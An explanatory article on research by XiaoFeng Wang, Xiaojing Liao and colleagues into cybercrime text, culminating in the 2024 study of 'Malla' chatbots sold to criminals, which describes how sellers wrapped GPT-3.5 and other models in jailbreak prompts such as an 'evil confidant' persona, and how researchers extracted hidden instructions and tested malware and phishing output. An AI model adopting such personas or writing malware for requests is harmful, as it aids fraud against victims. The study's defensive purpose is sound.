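# XiaoFeng Wang and Xiaojing Liao on cybercrime markets and generative AI

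## How Wang and Liao studied criminal markets before ChatGPT, 2016 to 2022

XiaoFeng Wang and Xiaojing Liao are computer security researchers who study how criminals trade, advertise and talk online. They worked together for years at Indiana University Bloomington, where they studied whether software could collect and interpret the written traces of cybercrime on a larger scale than human analysts can manage. Wang is now a professor of cybersecurity at Nanyang Technological University, according to NTU Singapore's *New Faculty at CCDS (2025)*, and Liao is an associate professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to the University of Illinois' *Xiaojing Liao*.

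Before their 2024 study of chatbots sold to criminals, Wang, Liao and their students spent eight years building tools to read security blogs, decode criminal slang and question fraudsters.

### Underground markets and language models

An underground market is a forum or marketplace where people advertise and sell criminal goods and services. Some are on the open web, while others can be reached only through Tor, a network that hides the location of both the visitor and the site. A seller posts a listing (one advertisement or sales thread), and other members reply with questions, complaints or recommendations. Silk Road, a marketplace best known for drugs, had an estimated 30,000 to 150,000 active users.

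Researchers study these markets because criminals do much of their business there in writing. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves' Cant*, argue that forum threads reveal criminals' methods, tools, infrastructure and business models, and that analysts can sometimes use them to predict what criminals will do next. This is difficult because the four forums in that study produced more than 4,000 threads a month, many of them in deliberately obscure language.

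From 2023, sellers also offered chatbots. A large language model (LLM) is trained on vast amounts of text and writes text or code in response to a request, called a prompt. A seller can put a new name and interface on an LLM that somebody else built; the LLM that produces the answers is then called the backend model. Developers usually train commercial LLMs to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak prompt is text written to make such a model answer anyway. An uncensored model answers these requests without a jailbreak prompt, because it never had the training and filters that produce refusals or because someone has removed them. Removal is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

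Wang and Liao's work up to 2022 relied on older techniques for analysing language and a good deal of manual labelling, without LLMs.

### Extracting threat indicators from security articles

One of their early joint projects dealt with text written by defenders. When analysts investigate an intrusion, they look for indicators of compromise, such as the address of a server that controls infected computers or the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a malicious file. They often publish these indicators in blog articles for other analysts. Intrusion detection systems need the indicators in structured records, which for years people made by copying them out of the articles by hand.

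*Acing the IOC Game*, a 2016 paper by Liao, Yuan and colleagues, described a program called iACE that automates the copying. Liao was then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Wang, a co-author, was at Indiana. Searching for every string of the right shape, such as any file name ending in ".zip", would also pick up the harmless files that articles about attacks mention. In the paper's example, a Trojan downloads a zip file from a server in one sentence, and Microsoft releases a patch, also a zip file, in another. Like a reader, iACE distinguishes the two by the grammar that ties the file name to the words around it.

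The program works through an article in stages:

- It discards articles that are unlikely to hold indicators, judging by their topic words, their length and their share of dictionary words.
- In the remaining articles it picks out sentences that contain both a string of the right shape and a suitable context word, such as "download" or "attachment". The authors assembled 5,283 context words, starting from the vocabulary of OpenIOC, a standard format for threat indicators.
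- A parser turns each sentence into a graph, with words as points and grammatical relations as links. iACE keeps the shortest path between the context word and the candidate string.
- A classifier compares that path with paths from 4,500 sentences that the authors had labelled, of which 1,500 held real indicators. The comparison counts the sequences of grammatical links that two paths share.
- If the path resembles those from the real examples, iACE writes an OpenIOC record that holds the indicator and its context.

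The team ran iACE on 71,000 articles from 45 security blogs, published over 13 years, and extracted about 900,000 indicators. They checked the output for 820 articles by hand and reported that 95% of the extracted indicators were correct (precision) and that the program found 90% of the real indicators (recall). The paper's rounded counts, 23,000 correct out of 25,000, put precision closer to 92%. On a separate sample of 500 articles, iACE had 98% precision and 93% recall, compared with 72% and 56% for a commercial extractor from the security company AlienVault.

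Liao and colleagues got a more interesting result by grouping articles that shared an IP address, a domain or an email address used to register a domain. The largest group held 396 articles and more than 7,000 indicators, and its articles rarely cited one another. They concluded that each blogger had unknowingly described part of a single campaign, which ran from 2009 to 2013. This is plausible, though unrelated gangs can also rent servers from the same host.

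iACE depends on writers who want their readers to understand them. Liao and colleagues were unsure how well it would cope with the irregular grammar of forums, even technical ones. Criminals' forums pose a further problem, since the people writing there often have reason to hide what they mean.

### Decoding dark jargon

Dark jargon consists of innocent-looking words that carry a hidden criminal meaning among forum users. On hacking forums, "rat" means a remote access trojan, which is malware that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. On Silk Road, "blueberry" meant marijuana. Before 2018, investigators compiled such words mostly by hand, and their lists became outdated. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) kept a long list of drug code words that critics called decades out of date.

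Yuan and colleagues, a team of four that included Liao and Wang, built a program called Cantreader to find code words automatically. They started from the observation that a code word replaces the name of a thing, but the words used around it stay the same. Words such as "eat" and "chocolate" appear near "popcorn" when people mean the snack, while "buds" and "nugz" appear near it when dealers mean marijuana.

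A technique called word embedding can measure this. It gives each word a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, which a small neural network learns from the words that appear near that word. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common.

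Cantreader compares how a word is used in two collections of text. Ordinary embedding cannot do this because training starts from random values, so vectors from separate runs are not comparable. When the authors trained a standard embedding model twice on the same Wikipedia text, the average similarity between a word's two vectors was only 0.49.

They solved this by training on both collections at once and giving every word two entries in the network's input layer, one for each collection. A vocabulary of V words therefore needs 2V input entries, while the rest of the network stays the same size and serves both collections. Each word gets two vectors, and the shared layers keep them on a common scale. When they used the same Wikipedia text for both collections, the average similarity rose to 0.98. When they swapped a few words in one copy, such as putting "archie" where "chemist" had been,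 the similarity for the swapped words fell to between 0.45 and 0.67.

A word's meaning can also shift between forums for harmless reasons, so Cantreader compares criminal forums with Reddit, which supplies ordinary informal English, and Reddit with Wikipedia. It reports a word as jargon only if the word's vectors differ between the criminal forum and Reddit but are similar between Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia comparison rules out words whose usage is unusual on Reddit rather than on the criminal forum, such as "damage", which Reddit users mention mostly when discussing video games.

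For example, Cantreader labelled "popcorn" as jargon because the similarity between its uses on Silk Road and Reddit was 0.256, compared with 0.474 between Reddit and Wikipedia. A separate component then identified the category of the hidden meaning. It starts with broad classes such as drugs or software, chooses the most probable one, and repeats this with narrower classes until none fits. For "popcorn" it reached marijuana, with a probability of 93%. The score of 0.256 is too high to fall below any of the cut-offs the paper lists for Silk Road against Reddit, which range from 0.094 to 0.214, so the example is best taken as an illustration of the logic.

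The authors set those cut-offs at 1.65 standard deviations below the average similarity for words with a comparable number of dictionary senses. About 5% of ordinary words would fall below such a cut-off by chance. The length of the resulting list therefore depends partly on the chosen cut-off, which makes the manual checks important.

Yuan and colleagues applied Cantreader to 375,993 threads posted between March 2008 and May 2016 on four forums: Silk Road, Darkode, Hack Forums and Nulled. The program reported 3,462 jargon terms. To estimate recall, the researchers assembled 774 known terms and found that Cantreader had caught 598 of them, or 77%. Some of the misses were probably faults in the reference list. The DEA listed "car" as a word for cocaine, but the researchers found no thread that used it that way. To estimate precision, they drew 200 of the other reported terms at random and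 confirmed 182 by reading, or 91%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

Drugs accounted for 736 of the terms, and 692 of those were missing from the DEA's lists. Drug dealers favoured the names of fruits and flavours, while sellers of hacking tools favoured mythological names such as "zeus" and "loki". "Rat" appeared in 9,445 threads. The researchers also used the vocabulary to identify 675 crime-related threads on Reddit, outside the criminals' own forums. Most were about the drug trade, and 73 had stayed up for more than a year.

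The paper also states that 25% of the communication traces contained at least one jargon term. This figure is not a reliable measure of jargon use on underground forums. It comes from dividing 376,989 traces with jargon by 1,497,735, a total that elsewhere in the paper covers both criminal and ordinary text. The four forums contain only 375,993 threads, fewer than the number of traces reported to contain jargon. Jargon was clearly common on these forums, but the share of threads that used it is uncertain.

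Cantreader handles only single words, so it misses coded phrases. It also cannot compare a word that never appears on Reddit. The researchers used a separate technique for purely criminal coinages such as "li0n", a name for a tool that disguises malware. They searched for unfamiliar words whose vectors were close to those of known jargon and found 478 more jargon words.

### Questioning fraudsters by chatbot

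Even a perfect decoder can only decode what people have posted. By the late 2010s, many fraudsters advertised in group chats but gave the details only in private conversations, one customer at a time. To collect those details, analysts had to talk to the fraudsters, which took more time than they had.

*Into the Deep Web*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2020, introduced Aubrey, a chatbot that held such conversations by itself. Peng Wang, also of Indiana, was the lead author, and XiaoFeng Wang and Liao were among the co-authors. The team aimed Aubrey at three trades in Chinese e-commerce fraud. SIM farmers rent out phone numbers so that clients can pass text-message checks when opening accounts. Account merchants sell fraudulent accounts in bulk. Fraud order operators hire people to place fake orders that inflate a shop's sales, or to buy up discounted goods beyond a platform's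 limits.

The researchers first joined 150 groups on QQ, a Chinese messaging service, and gathered about a million messages. Classifiers examined the keywords, length and frequency of the 20,265 members' messages and picked out about 4,400 people who seemed to work in one of the three trades. Aubrey then approached some of them, posing as a small-time worker looking for supplies or jobs. A simple program could play this role because the conversations follow a routine in which the worker asks something, the fraudster answers, and the next question is easy to predict.

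Aubrey's questions came from 20 real conversations between fraudsters and security analysts at a leading Chinese online retailer (Company A in the paper). Software divided the conversations into topics, and each topic became a state in a finite state machine, a model in which a program is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by rule. The researchers checked the states by hand and added similar questions from group chats and forums. Aubrey asked SIM farmers whether they had SIM cards, then which gateway (the website that hands out the numbers) to use, then where the cards came from. It finished by asking about related trades, for example whether the farmer knew a site that sold accounts.

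Aubrey chose its next message based on the fraudster's reply. If the reply contained the information Aubrey wanted, such as a web address, the program went on to the next missing item. If the fraudster said no, it skipped to the closing question about other trades. When the fraudster asked a question, such as how many accounts the worker needed, Aubrey searched 750,000 question-and-answer pairs, drawn mostly from the groups and two forums, for the most similar question and sent its answer. If a reply fitted none of these cases, Aubrey tried another question on the same topic, and after two attempts without progress it moved on.

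In September and October 2018 Aubrey contacted 545 people, and 470 of them talked to it. Only one asked outright whether it was a bot. Conversations lasted four minutes on average.

From these chats Wang and colleagues obtained 40 SIM gateways, 38 sites that sold accounts and 65 networks that recruited people for fraudulent orders. Search engines returned nothing for 93% of the sites. The gateways gave access to at least 323,000 phone numbers, while group chats had revealed only about 7,000. Fraudsters told Aubrey the names of the gateways or gave it software, and the researchers queried these for the numbers. Company A verified 190,000 of the numbers and found that fraudsters had already used 90% of these to register accounts on its platform.

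The researchers also found that private chats produced a useful link in 318 of every thousand exchanges, against 2 in every thousand group messages. This comparison somewhat overstates Aubrey's advantage, because an exchange includes both a question and its answer, while a group message is often a repeat. The same 470 people posted about 68,000 messages to their groups in a month, but only some 10,000 were distinct. Group chats also revealed more than Aubrey did about fraudulent orders, because operators who need many workers announce their jobs to everyone.

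The paper's income estimates deserve less confidence. To estimate what account merchants earn, the team tracked one popular storefront's stock for 16 months and counted every drop as sales, which came to 5.7 million accounts and about $48,000 a month. When they made several purchases themselves, the stock fell accordingly. They estimated a SIM farmer's income at $8,900 a month, based on what eight farmers told someone posing as a customer about their stock and on the assumption that each phone number is used to register accounts on ten websites.

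Deceiving people and buying from criminals raise ethical problems, so the team followed rules agreed with the university's ethics board and Company A. Aubrey never asked for personal information. The researchers posted a notice in the groups that they might record discussions, bought as little as possible, and did not log in to the accounts they bought.

### What criminals will tell a stranger

Wang and Liao continued this kind of work under a grant from the US National Science Foundation. *Understanding and Discovering Emerging Cybercrimes through Automatic Analysis of Online Text Traces* (Wang, Liao and Zhai, 2022) lists the jargon study and the fraud chatbot paper among the project's publications. The third investigator, Chengxiang Zhai, was at the University of Illinois. The project's later papers included further work on interpreting jargon (2021) and a study of how drug sellers manipulate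 search results for local businesses (2022).

The jargon and chatbot studies began with criminals' own words, whereas iACE used other people's accounts of criminals' attacks. All three projects automated the reading, but people labeled examples beforehand and checked samples of the output.

Human checking can establish that a program has understood a text correctly, but not that the text is true or that it covers what criminals prefer not to mention. Cantreader had access only to posts on four forums, and Aubrey only to what criminals would tell an unknown small customer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not guarantee the reliability of what fraudsters told them. Company A's records resolved this doubt for many of the phone numbers, but the farmers' claims about their stock had no such outside check. Listings on an underground market call for the same caution. They show what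 a seller offers and at what price, but a researcher has to obtain the product and try it to find out whether it works.

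## The first count of criminal chatbot services, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 Wang and Liao, with their Indiana colleagues Zilong Lin and Jian Cui, began buying chatbots from people who advertised them on criminal forums. In August 2024 they presented the results at the USENIX Security conference as the first systematic study of the trade (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024, *Malla*). The paper lists the same two National Science Foundation grants (1801432 and 1850725) as Wang and colleagues' text-traces project.

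The authors use "Malla" to mean an application built on an LLM and offered for malicious use, and they divide Mallas into two kinds. Malla services are paid products that sellers advertise on underground markets. Malla projects are bots that anyone can use on public chatbot-hosting sites. The study's headline figure of 212 Mallas combines 14 services and 198 projects. Only the services were products on sale to criminals, so the headline figure is about 15 times the number of underground market products in the study.

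### From 13,353 listings to 14 services

The team wrote programs to search nine underground markets: five marketplaces on Tor and four forums, including Hack Forums and XSS.is. They left out illegal drugs and concentrated on malware and other hacking products. Using 145 keywords related to language models, they gathered 13,353 listings from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 12 October 2023. Only 25 of these listings, on five of the markets, advertised Mallas, and they covered 14 services. The researchers manually recorded each product's name, price and claimed functions.

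Sellers advertised all 14 services as able to write malicious code, and ten of them as also able to write phishing emails. Some sellers described their product only as an uncensored chatbot, but Lin and colleagues counted these as malicious because the sellers' own screenshots showed the chatbots writing malware. Sellers sometimes disputed the malicious label. WormGPT's maker first advertised it on Hack Forums for "all sorts of illegal stuff", according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2023). By the end of July 2023, its Telegram channel carried the announcement "We are uncensored, not blackhat!"

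The 25 listings are less than 0.2% of the 13,353 returned by the keyword search, but this percentage does not measure the chatbots' share of criminal trade, because broad keywords such as "GPT" also return unrelated listings. The count covers only nine sites, so it would have missed anyone who sold only through Telegram, where WormGPT's maker also sold licences.

The first listing, for CodeGPT, appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023. Lin and colleagues report that the number of listings rose from two to 12 within July and August. Listings are a poor measure of growth because a single seller posted 11 of the 25 across two marketplaces. The services' release dates are a better measure, and they also suggest rapid growth that summer, since ten of the 14 services came out in July or August 2023.

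### Buying from the sellers

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services. They always asked first for a voucher copy, a free sample that sellers give to reviewers, and paid only if they didn't receive one. Two sellers supplied free copies, and the team bought the other seven services. Indiana University's ethics board approved the study and helped write the rules for conversations and purchases, including one that barred the researchers from trying to identify the sellers. The team also followed US guidance on sting operations.

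The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it performed, and refused to sell. The websites for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT promised to email access automatically after a Bitcoin payment, but the researchers paid all three and received nothing. Other forum members reported the same experience with WormGPT, and users also complained of scams involving DarkBERT and DarkBARD.

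Of the ten services the team paid for, three delivered nothing. That is too small a sample for a general fraud rate, but it shows that a listing, a price and a working payment page do not prove that a chatbot exists. Because of the failed purchases, the team could not examine WormGPT or FraudGPT, which were among the best-known names in this market.

### Public bots on Poe and FlowGPT

Poe (run by the question-and-answer company Quora) and FlowGPT are websites where users can build a chatbot by choosing a backend model and writing instructions for it. Other users can then talk to the bot. Some sellers used Poe to show off their products, which led the researchers to look for malicious bots that people had simply published there.

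They used GPT-4 to extract 73 search terms from the service listings, then searched both sites for them. This produced 749 candidate bots, 575 on Poe and 174 on FlowGPT. They then ran an off-the-shelf classifier for "not safe for work" text on each bot's title, description and other visible wording, which flagged 571 bots as suspicious.

Finally, the researchers tested the bots' answers. They had taken 45 examples of malicious requests from the sellers' screenshots: 35 for malware, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They sent such requests to the suspicious bots, three times each, and counted a bot as a Malla project if at least one of the three answers was usable. Code was usable if it compiled, an email if a broad audience could read it, and a web page if a browser could run it. They found 198 projects, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Of these, 184 could produce malicious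 code, 80 phishing emails and 31 phishing pages.

This test is better than judging a bot by its name, but it is easy to pass. Each bot received many requests, with three tries at each, so one that complied only occasionally would still pass. An ordinary bot on the same backend model might sometimes have passed too. The evidence of a maker's bad intentions therefore comes mainly from the search terms and the text classifier, and classifiers of that type detect sexual or offensive language rather than signs of crime. The 198 are best understood as public bots that were presented as unrestricted and sometimes gave usable answers to criminal requests.

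According to FlowGPT's published usage figures, the Malla projects there averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with about 3,800 for a random sample of 100 other bots. Both figures are means, which a few very popular bots can raise considerably, and the usage counts do not separate fraudsters from people who were only curious.

The researchers queried the bots from one registered account, kept within the daily limits and deleted the chat history after each session.

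### Which models did the work

Sellers rarely named the company whose model they were using, and some advertised a technology of their own, so Lin and colleagues set out to identify the underlying models. This was easy for the public bots, because Poe and FlowGPT name the backend model on each bot's page. Of the 198 projects, 174 (88%) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 14 used Anthropic's Claude-instant, six used OpenAI's GPT-4, and two used Anthropic's Claude-2-100k. The remaining two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model that its makers had adapted from Meta's LLaMA for role-play.

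Of the 198 bots, 196 ran on commercial models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. The researchers suggest that bot makers favoured GPT-3.5 because it had no query limit and because more jailbreak prompts were circulating for it than for GPT-4. Bot makers could also choose only from the models their hosting sites offered, which partly explains the proportions. Most of the bots displayed the instructions their makers had written for the model, and the researchers recovered hidden instructions from 54 of the 55 that did not.

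The nine paid services took more work to investigate. Two of them, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were jailbreak prompts, which their sellers offered for ten of Hack Forums' own tokens. The other seven relied on a model, which the team identified from several kinds of evidence.

| Service | Listed price | Backend model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | its page on Poe |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | network traffic |
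| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | classifier, network traffic |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | source code |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | source code |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | classifier, its own chat page |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | classifier, download link in its code |

WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code, so the researchers could read which model each program contacted. For services that ran on a website, they recorded the data passing between their computer and the site. This data identified the model behind BadGPT. For EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT, they found only clues that a seller could have faked, such as a model's name in the traffic or a claim on the chat page.

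They therefore built a classifier to predict which model wrote a given answer. The six candidates were three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, Davinci-003 and Davinci-002) and three open-weight ones (Pygmalion-13B, GPT-J and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored). Each candidate answered the same set of requests for malicious code, which gave the team 15,114 responses of known origin, according to Lin and colleagues' description of their published data. The researchers split each response into text and code, then used BERT to turn the text into a vector and Code2Vec to do the same for the code. They joined the two vectors and trained a neural network to identify the model from the combined vector.

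They measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, training the network on four fifths of the responses, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. Precision and recall were both 0.86, whereas guessing among six equally common models would be right about one time in six. The network attributed EscapeGPT's answers to GPT-3.5, DarkGPT's to Davinci-003 and FreedomGPT's to Luna.

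A classifier of this type can only select from the models it was trained to recognize, so if DarkGPT had used a seventh model, the network would still have classified it as one of the six. The three identifications are fairly convincing because each one matched the clue the researchers had already found by other means.

Six of the seven services passed their customers' requests to OpenAI. The seventh, FreedomGPT, used an open-weight model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 published by a company called Tap. The paper nevertheless classes Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, two older OpenAI models, as uncensored, because WolfGPT and Evil-GPT obtained malicious output from them without a jailbreak prompt. EscapeGPT's seller also claimed to offer an uncensored model, but the service ran on GPT-3.5.

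The only source for WormGPT's backend is its maker, who told Krebs on Security that the service had used GPT-J, a small open-weight model, since its launch. He also conceded that WormGPT "has no difference from any other uncensored AI", apart from what he called its big dataset. Lin and colleagues included GPT-J among their six candidate models, but they had no copy of WormGPT to compare it with.

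### Prices and WormGPT's income

Most sellers charged by the month. Lin and colleagues' conference slides list WormGPT at €109 a month and FraudGPT at €90, while BLACKHATGPT was the most expensive subscription at $199. Sellers tried to undercut one another. EscapeGPT's seller, for example, advertised it as cheaper and better than WormGPT.

The authors suggest that prices depended on technique, with services built on jailbreak prompts costing less than those built on specially trained models. Their findings give this little support. They cite EscapeGPT as a specially trained service, but they traced it to GPT-3.5. BadGPT charged almost twice as much for access to the same model.

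They also argue that chatbots offered criminals a cheaper route to malware. They compare BLACKHATGPT, at $199 a month, with the Charybdis worm, which a forum member sold for $399. But two months of BLACKHATGPT cost $398, and the products differ. The worm was sold as finished malware, while code from the chatbot may need repair. WormGPT's maker asked far more for a private installation, around $5,800, according to Xataka On's *Cybercriminals Are Selling Unfiltered AI Models*.

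To estimate income, the researchers examined the cryptocurrency addresses they had collected and found two that belonged to WormGPT, one for Bitcoin and one for Ethereum. Anyone can look up payments to such addresses in public records. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the two addresses received 84 payments, 27 in bitcoin and 57 in ether. The researchers confirmed that the amounts matched the seller's prices and put the total at $28,325.

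That total is almost certainly too high. The authors value the 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin. StatMuse's *bitcoin price monthly 2023* shows that bitcoin traded between $24,930 and $31,815 from July to September, which makes the bitcoin payments worth roughly $6,000 to $7,700. The authors value the 2.41 ether at $1,542, which is too low. At the prices of about $1,630 to $1,920 in the table *Ethereum Price in 2023*, it was worth between $3,900 and $4,600. Together the payments were worth about $10,000 to $12,000.

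The authors probably recorded the price of one whole coin in each currency by mistake, instead of the value of the amount received. On 12 October 2023, the last day covered by the search for listings, one bitcoin cost between $26,558 and $26,921, according to StatMuse. A day later, one ether cost $1,543, according to Forkast's *Weekly Market Wrap*. The lower total also fits the seller's prices better. It averages $118 to $147 per payment, close to the price of a month's subscription, whereas $28,325 would average $337.

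Even the corrected figure measures what customers paid, not what they received. According to Xataka On, WormGPT disappeared on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs on Security identified its maker. The payments continued for another five weeks. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* adds that the maker wiped the service's channel, leaving customers with only what they had already gained from their scams. Lin and colleagues noticed a service that announced its closure under media pressure but kept its shop open, and they paid WormGPT for access they never received. Some of the 84 payments, which may include the researchers' own, probably bought nothing.

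The two addresses may also cover only part of the business. WormGPT's maker told Krebs on Security that roughly 200 customers had paid, and the site gave licence prices of €500 to €5,000. Even at the lowest price, 200 customers would have brought in €100,000. Nobody has confirmed his claim, and he had an obvious interest in appearing popular. Tom's Hardware's *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend* gave a much lower price of €60 a month or €550 a year. The public payment records are evidence of a small business that took in thousands of dollars a month for a short time.

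### Disclosure and survival

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Tap, whose models the Mallas used, and to Poe and FlowGPT. When they first wrote up the study, Poe was investigating the list of bots and Anthropic was still in discussions with them. The researchers also published the malicious requests and jailbreak prompts they had collected, so that companies could improve their filters. Sellers can read them too, though many of the jailbreak prompts were already public.

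Before this, the hosting companies had done little to hinder the sellers. XXXGPT's demonstration bot stayed on Poe the whole time the team watched it, from July to October 2023, although Poe's rules forbade it. Several sellers ran their shops on ordinary commercial services such as Sellix, which handles cryptocurrency payments, and Netlify, which hosts websites. All the shops the team had found were still open when it submitted the paper.

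Most of the chatbots depended on a company that could withdraw the underlying model. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT relied on Davinci-002 or Davinci-003, which OpenAI retired on 4 January 2024. After that date, none of the three could work unless its seller moved it to another model.

OpenAI withdrew those models to make better use of its computing capacity and move developers to newer models, not to stop criminals. It had given those reasons six months earlier in a notice, *GPT-4 API general availability*. Developers who used Davinci-003 could switch by changing the model's name in their software, although a newer model might have refused more of the requests.

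By June 2024, Lin and colleagues had noted at least seven new services, including EvilAI on Hack Forums, Machiavelli GPT on BreachForums and Abrax666 on XSS.is. They left testing them for later work.

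## How well the services worked, and what the authors told the public, 2024

A chatbot that accepts criminals' requests is of little use to them if its code does not run or its phishing emails fool nobody. The Indiana team had access to nine services, so they could check what buyers received. They tested the 198 public bots in the same way.

### Automated checks

In September and October 2023, Lin and colleagues sent 31 of the malicious requests from the sellers' screenshots to every service and bot, three times each. Twenty-one were for code in Python, C or C++, five were for phishing emails and five were for phishing pages. The researchers left out 14 requests for code in another language or in no specified language, because code in such a mix of languages is hard to check automatically.

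Each answer then went through three checks:

- The answer had to contain code, an email or a web page. An email needed only a subject line or a greeting such as "Dear".
- The result had to be usable, by the same standard as in the search for public bots. For Python code, compiling means little more than having correct syntax. Emails had to score 12 or less on the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs.
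- The result had to escape detection. The team submitted code and web pages to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many companies' malware scanners, and emails to a spam filter called OOPSpam.

Every score is a percentage of all answers, so an answer that failed one check also counted as a failure in the next.

| Source of answers | Code compiled | Code compiled and undetected | Email readable | Email readable and undetected | Web page displayed |
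|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | 67% | 67% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | 65% | 63% | 87% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | 57% | 52% | 93% | 27% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | 52% | 52% | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 29% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 13% |
| BadGPT | 22% | 19% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | 21% | 21% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
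| Poe bots (mean) | 26% | 25% | 21% | 5% | 21% |
| FlowGPT bots (mean) | 30% | 29% | 21% | 4% | 20% |

EscapeGPT and DarkGPT were best at writing code, and WolfGPT was best at writing emails. On average, the services produced code that compiled in about 37% of attempts and a readable email that passed the spam filter in about 16%. EscapeGPT produced a working web page every time, while the other eight services together produced 20 in 120 attempts.

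Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly at all three tasks, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and was among the better services for code and readable emails. Five of the nine services ran on the same model, GPT-3.5, as Lin and colleagues showed in their conference slides, yet their success rates for code ranged from 5% to 67%. Differences in how well the sellers' jailbreak prompts worked probably explain much of that gap.

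The prompts often failed. When the researchers asked the public bots for phishing pages, 55% of the answers on Poe and 48% on FlowGPT were refusals on ethical grounds. The commercial models' safety training was still having an effect, although a determined user could ask again.

Other researchers can repeat the scoring with Lin and colleagues' code repository, *malicious-gpt* (2024). Its results are nearly the same as the paper's, although Evil-GPT's rate for code is 54% instead of 57%.

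### What the scores mean

The detection results are less impressive than they look. WolfGPT's emails passed the spam filter largely because they were short. They averaged 67 words and about three typical spam words, compared with 196 and about eight for the other services' emails. VirusTotal flagged almost none of the code, but a harmless program would also have passed. Scanners are also best at recognizing files that resemble known malware, and these programs were new.

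Two security professionals spent four days examining 30 undetected code samples and 30 undetected web pages, half from services and half from public bots, to find out how many were malicious. Three of the pages and four of the code samples were harmless, including some code that only processed text. The remaining code was for attacks such as stealing browser cookies, deleting files or giving an attacker remote control of a computer. The review did not establish that the attacks would succeed.

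Lin and colleagues also compared the services with public jailbreak prompts. They found 96 that still worked on GPT-3.5 and used them to generate 3,908 answers containing code. They then compared these answers with 146 from the services. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The closest matches for MakerGPT and XXXGPT scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one pair, the code was identical except for the comments.

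Those were the extremes, and average similarity was only about 0.2 to 0.26 for the services the team tested directly. A pool of 3,908 answers also offers many chances for a close match. EscapeGPT gives better evidence that sellers repackaged free material. The researchers got it to reveal part of its hidden instructions, which cast the model as a "blackhat evil confidant". A public jailbreak prompt called "Evil Confidant" used much the same story.

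### Exploits for real vulnerabilities

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a specific flaw in a program. Some sellers advertised that their chatbots could write one from a link to the flaw's entry in a public catalogue, so the researchers sent the same requests to all nine services.

Two of the flaws were in VICIdial, an open-source program for call centres. Both allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that should accept only ordinary text. The services produced 50 supposed exploits for these two flaws, of which 22 compiled. Lin and colleagues installed the vulnerable version of VICIdial and ran all 22. None changed the database or exposed any data. Many only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it.

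The request gave the models only a link, and GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, before anyone had published these flaws. The sellers' advertised method failed for these two flaws in 2023, but the result does not show how well a skilled user would have done with a full description of the flaw, or how newer models would perform.

The team then tried a much easier target, WebGoat, a training program with deliberate security holes. They added 17 programs written for a third flaw, a buffer overflow in a Siemens device, because they did not have the device to test them on. (In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than a program has room for, which can disrupt the program or let the attacker take control.) Seven of the 39 programs contained attacks that worked on WebGoat.

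XXXGPT and BadGPT produced all seven, although both had scored poorly on whether their code compiled. Compilation rates are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a service can produce a working attack. The services could reproduce textbook attacks, which a beginner can also find in a tutorial, but could not adapt them to a real product.

### Phishing emails and websites

To test the phishing output, the researchers recruited US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of 83 after removing incomplete or rushed questionnaires. Each participant saw nine emails and nine websites and said whether each was phishing, with "sort of" as a third option. The examples came from six pools of 30, three of emails and three of websites. In each set of three, one pool was made by Mallas, one was phishing from before GPT-3.5, and one was genuine.

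| Type of example | Emails judged to be phishing | Websites judged to be phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Mallas | 192 of 246 (78%) | 194 of 266 (73%) |
| Older phishing | 174 of 251 (69%) | 139 of 240 (58%) |
| Genuine | 93 of 250 (37%) | 108 of 241 (45%) |

Participants recognized the Mallas' phishing more often than the older phishing, by nine percentage points for emails and 15 for websites. The email difference is the less certain of the two, because the sample was small and each person judged several examples. Participants also suspected many genuine messages, and they labelled 45% of the real websites as phishing. Recognizing 58% of the older phishing sites therefore shows only a modest ability to tell phishing sites from real ones.

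The authors found that urgency was a likely reason for the difference. About 77% of the Malla emails urgently demanded account details or some other immediate action, compared with 30% of the older ones. One Malla email told Tesla customers to log in within 24 hours to protect their accounts. The older emails more often invited the reader to reply or to open an attachment, such as an invoice. Participants who distrusted the Malla emails often mentioned the urgency.

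This may reflect the requests more than the models, since all the Malla emails came from the five requests in the sellers' advertisements. A criminal who asked for a polite invoice might have got a more convincing email. The study also hid sender and web addresses, which are among the main clues people use to spot phishing, because the Mallas did not supply any. The results show that the kind of phishing the sellers advertised was no better than what criminals were already writing, and probably worse.

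### The search for real victims

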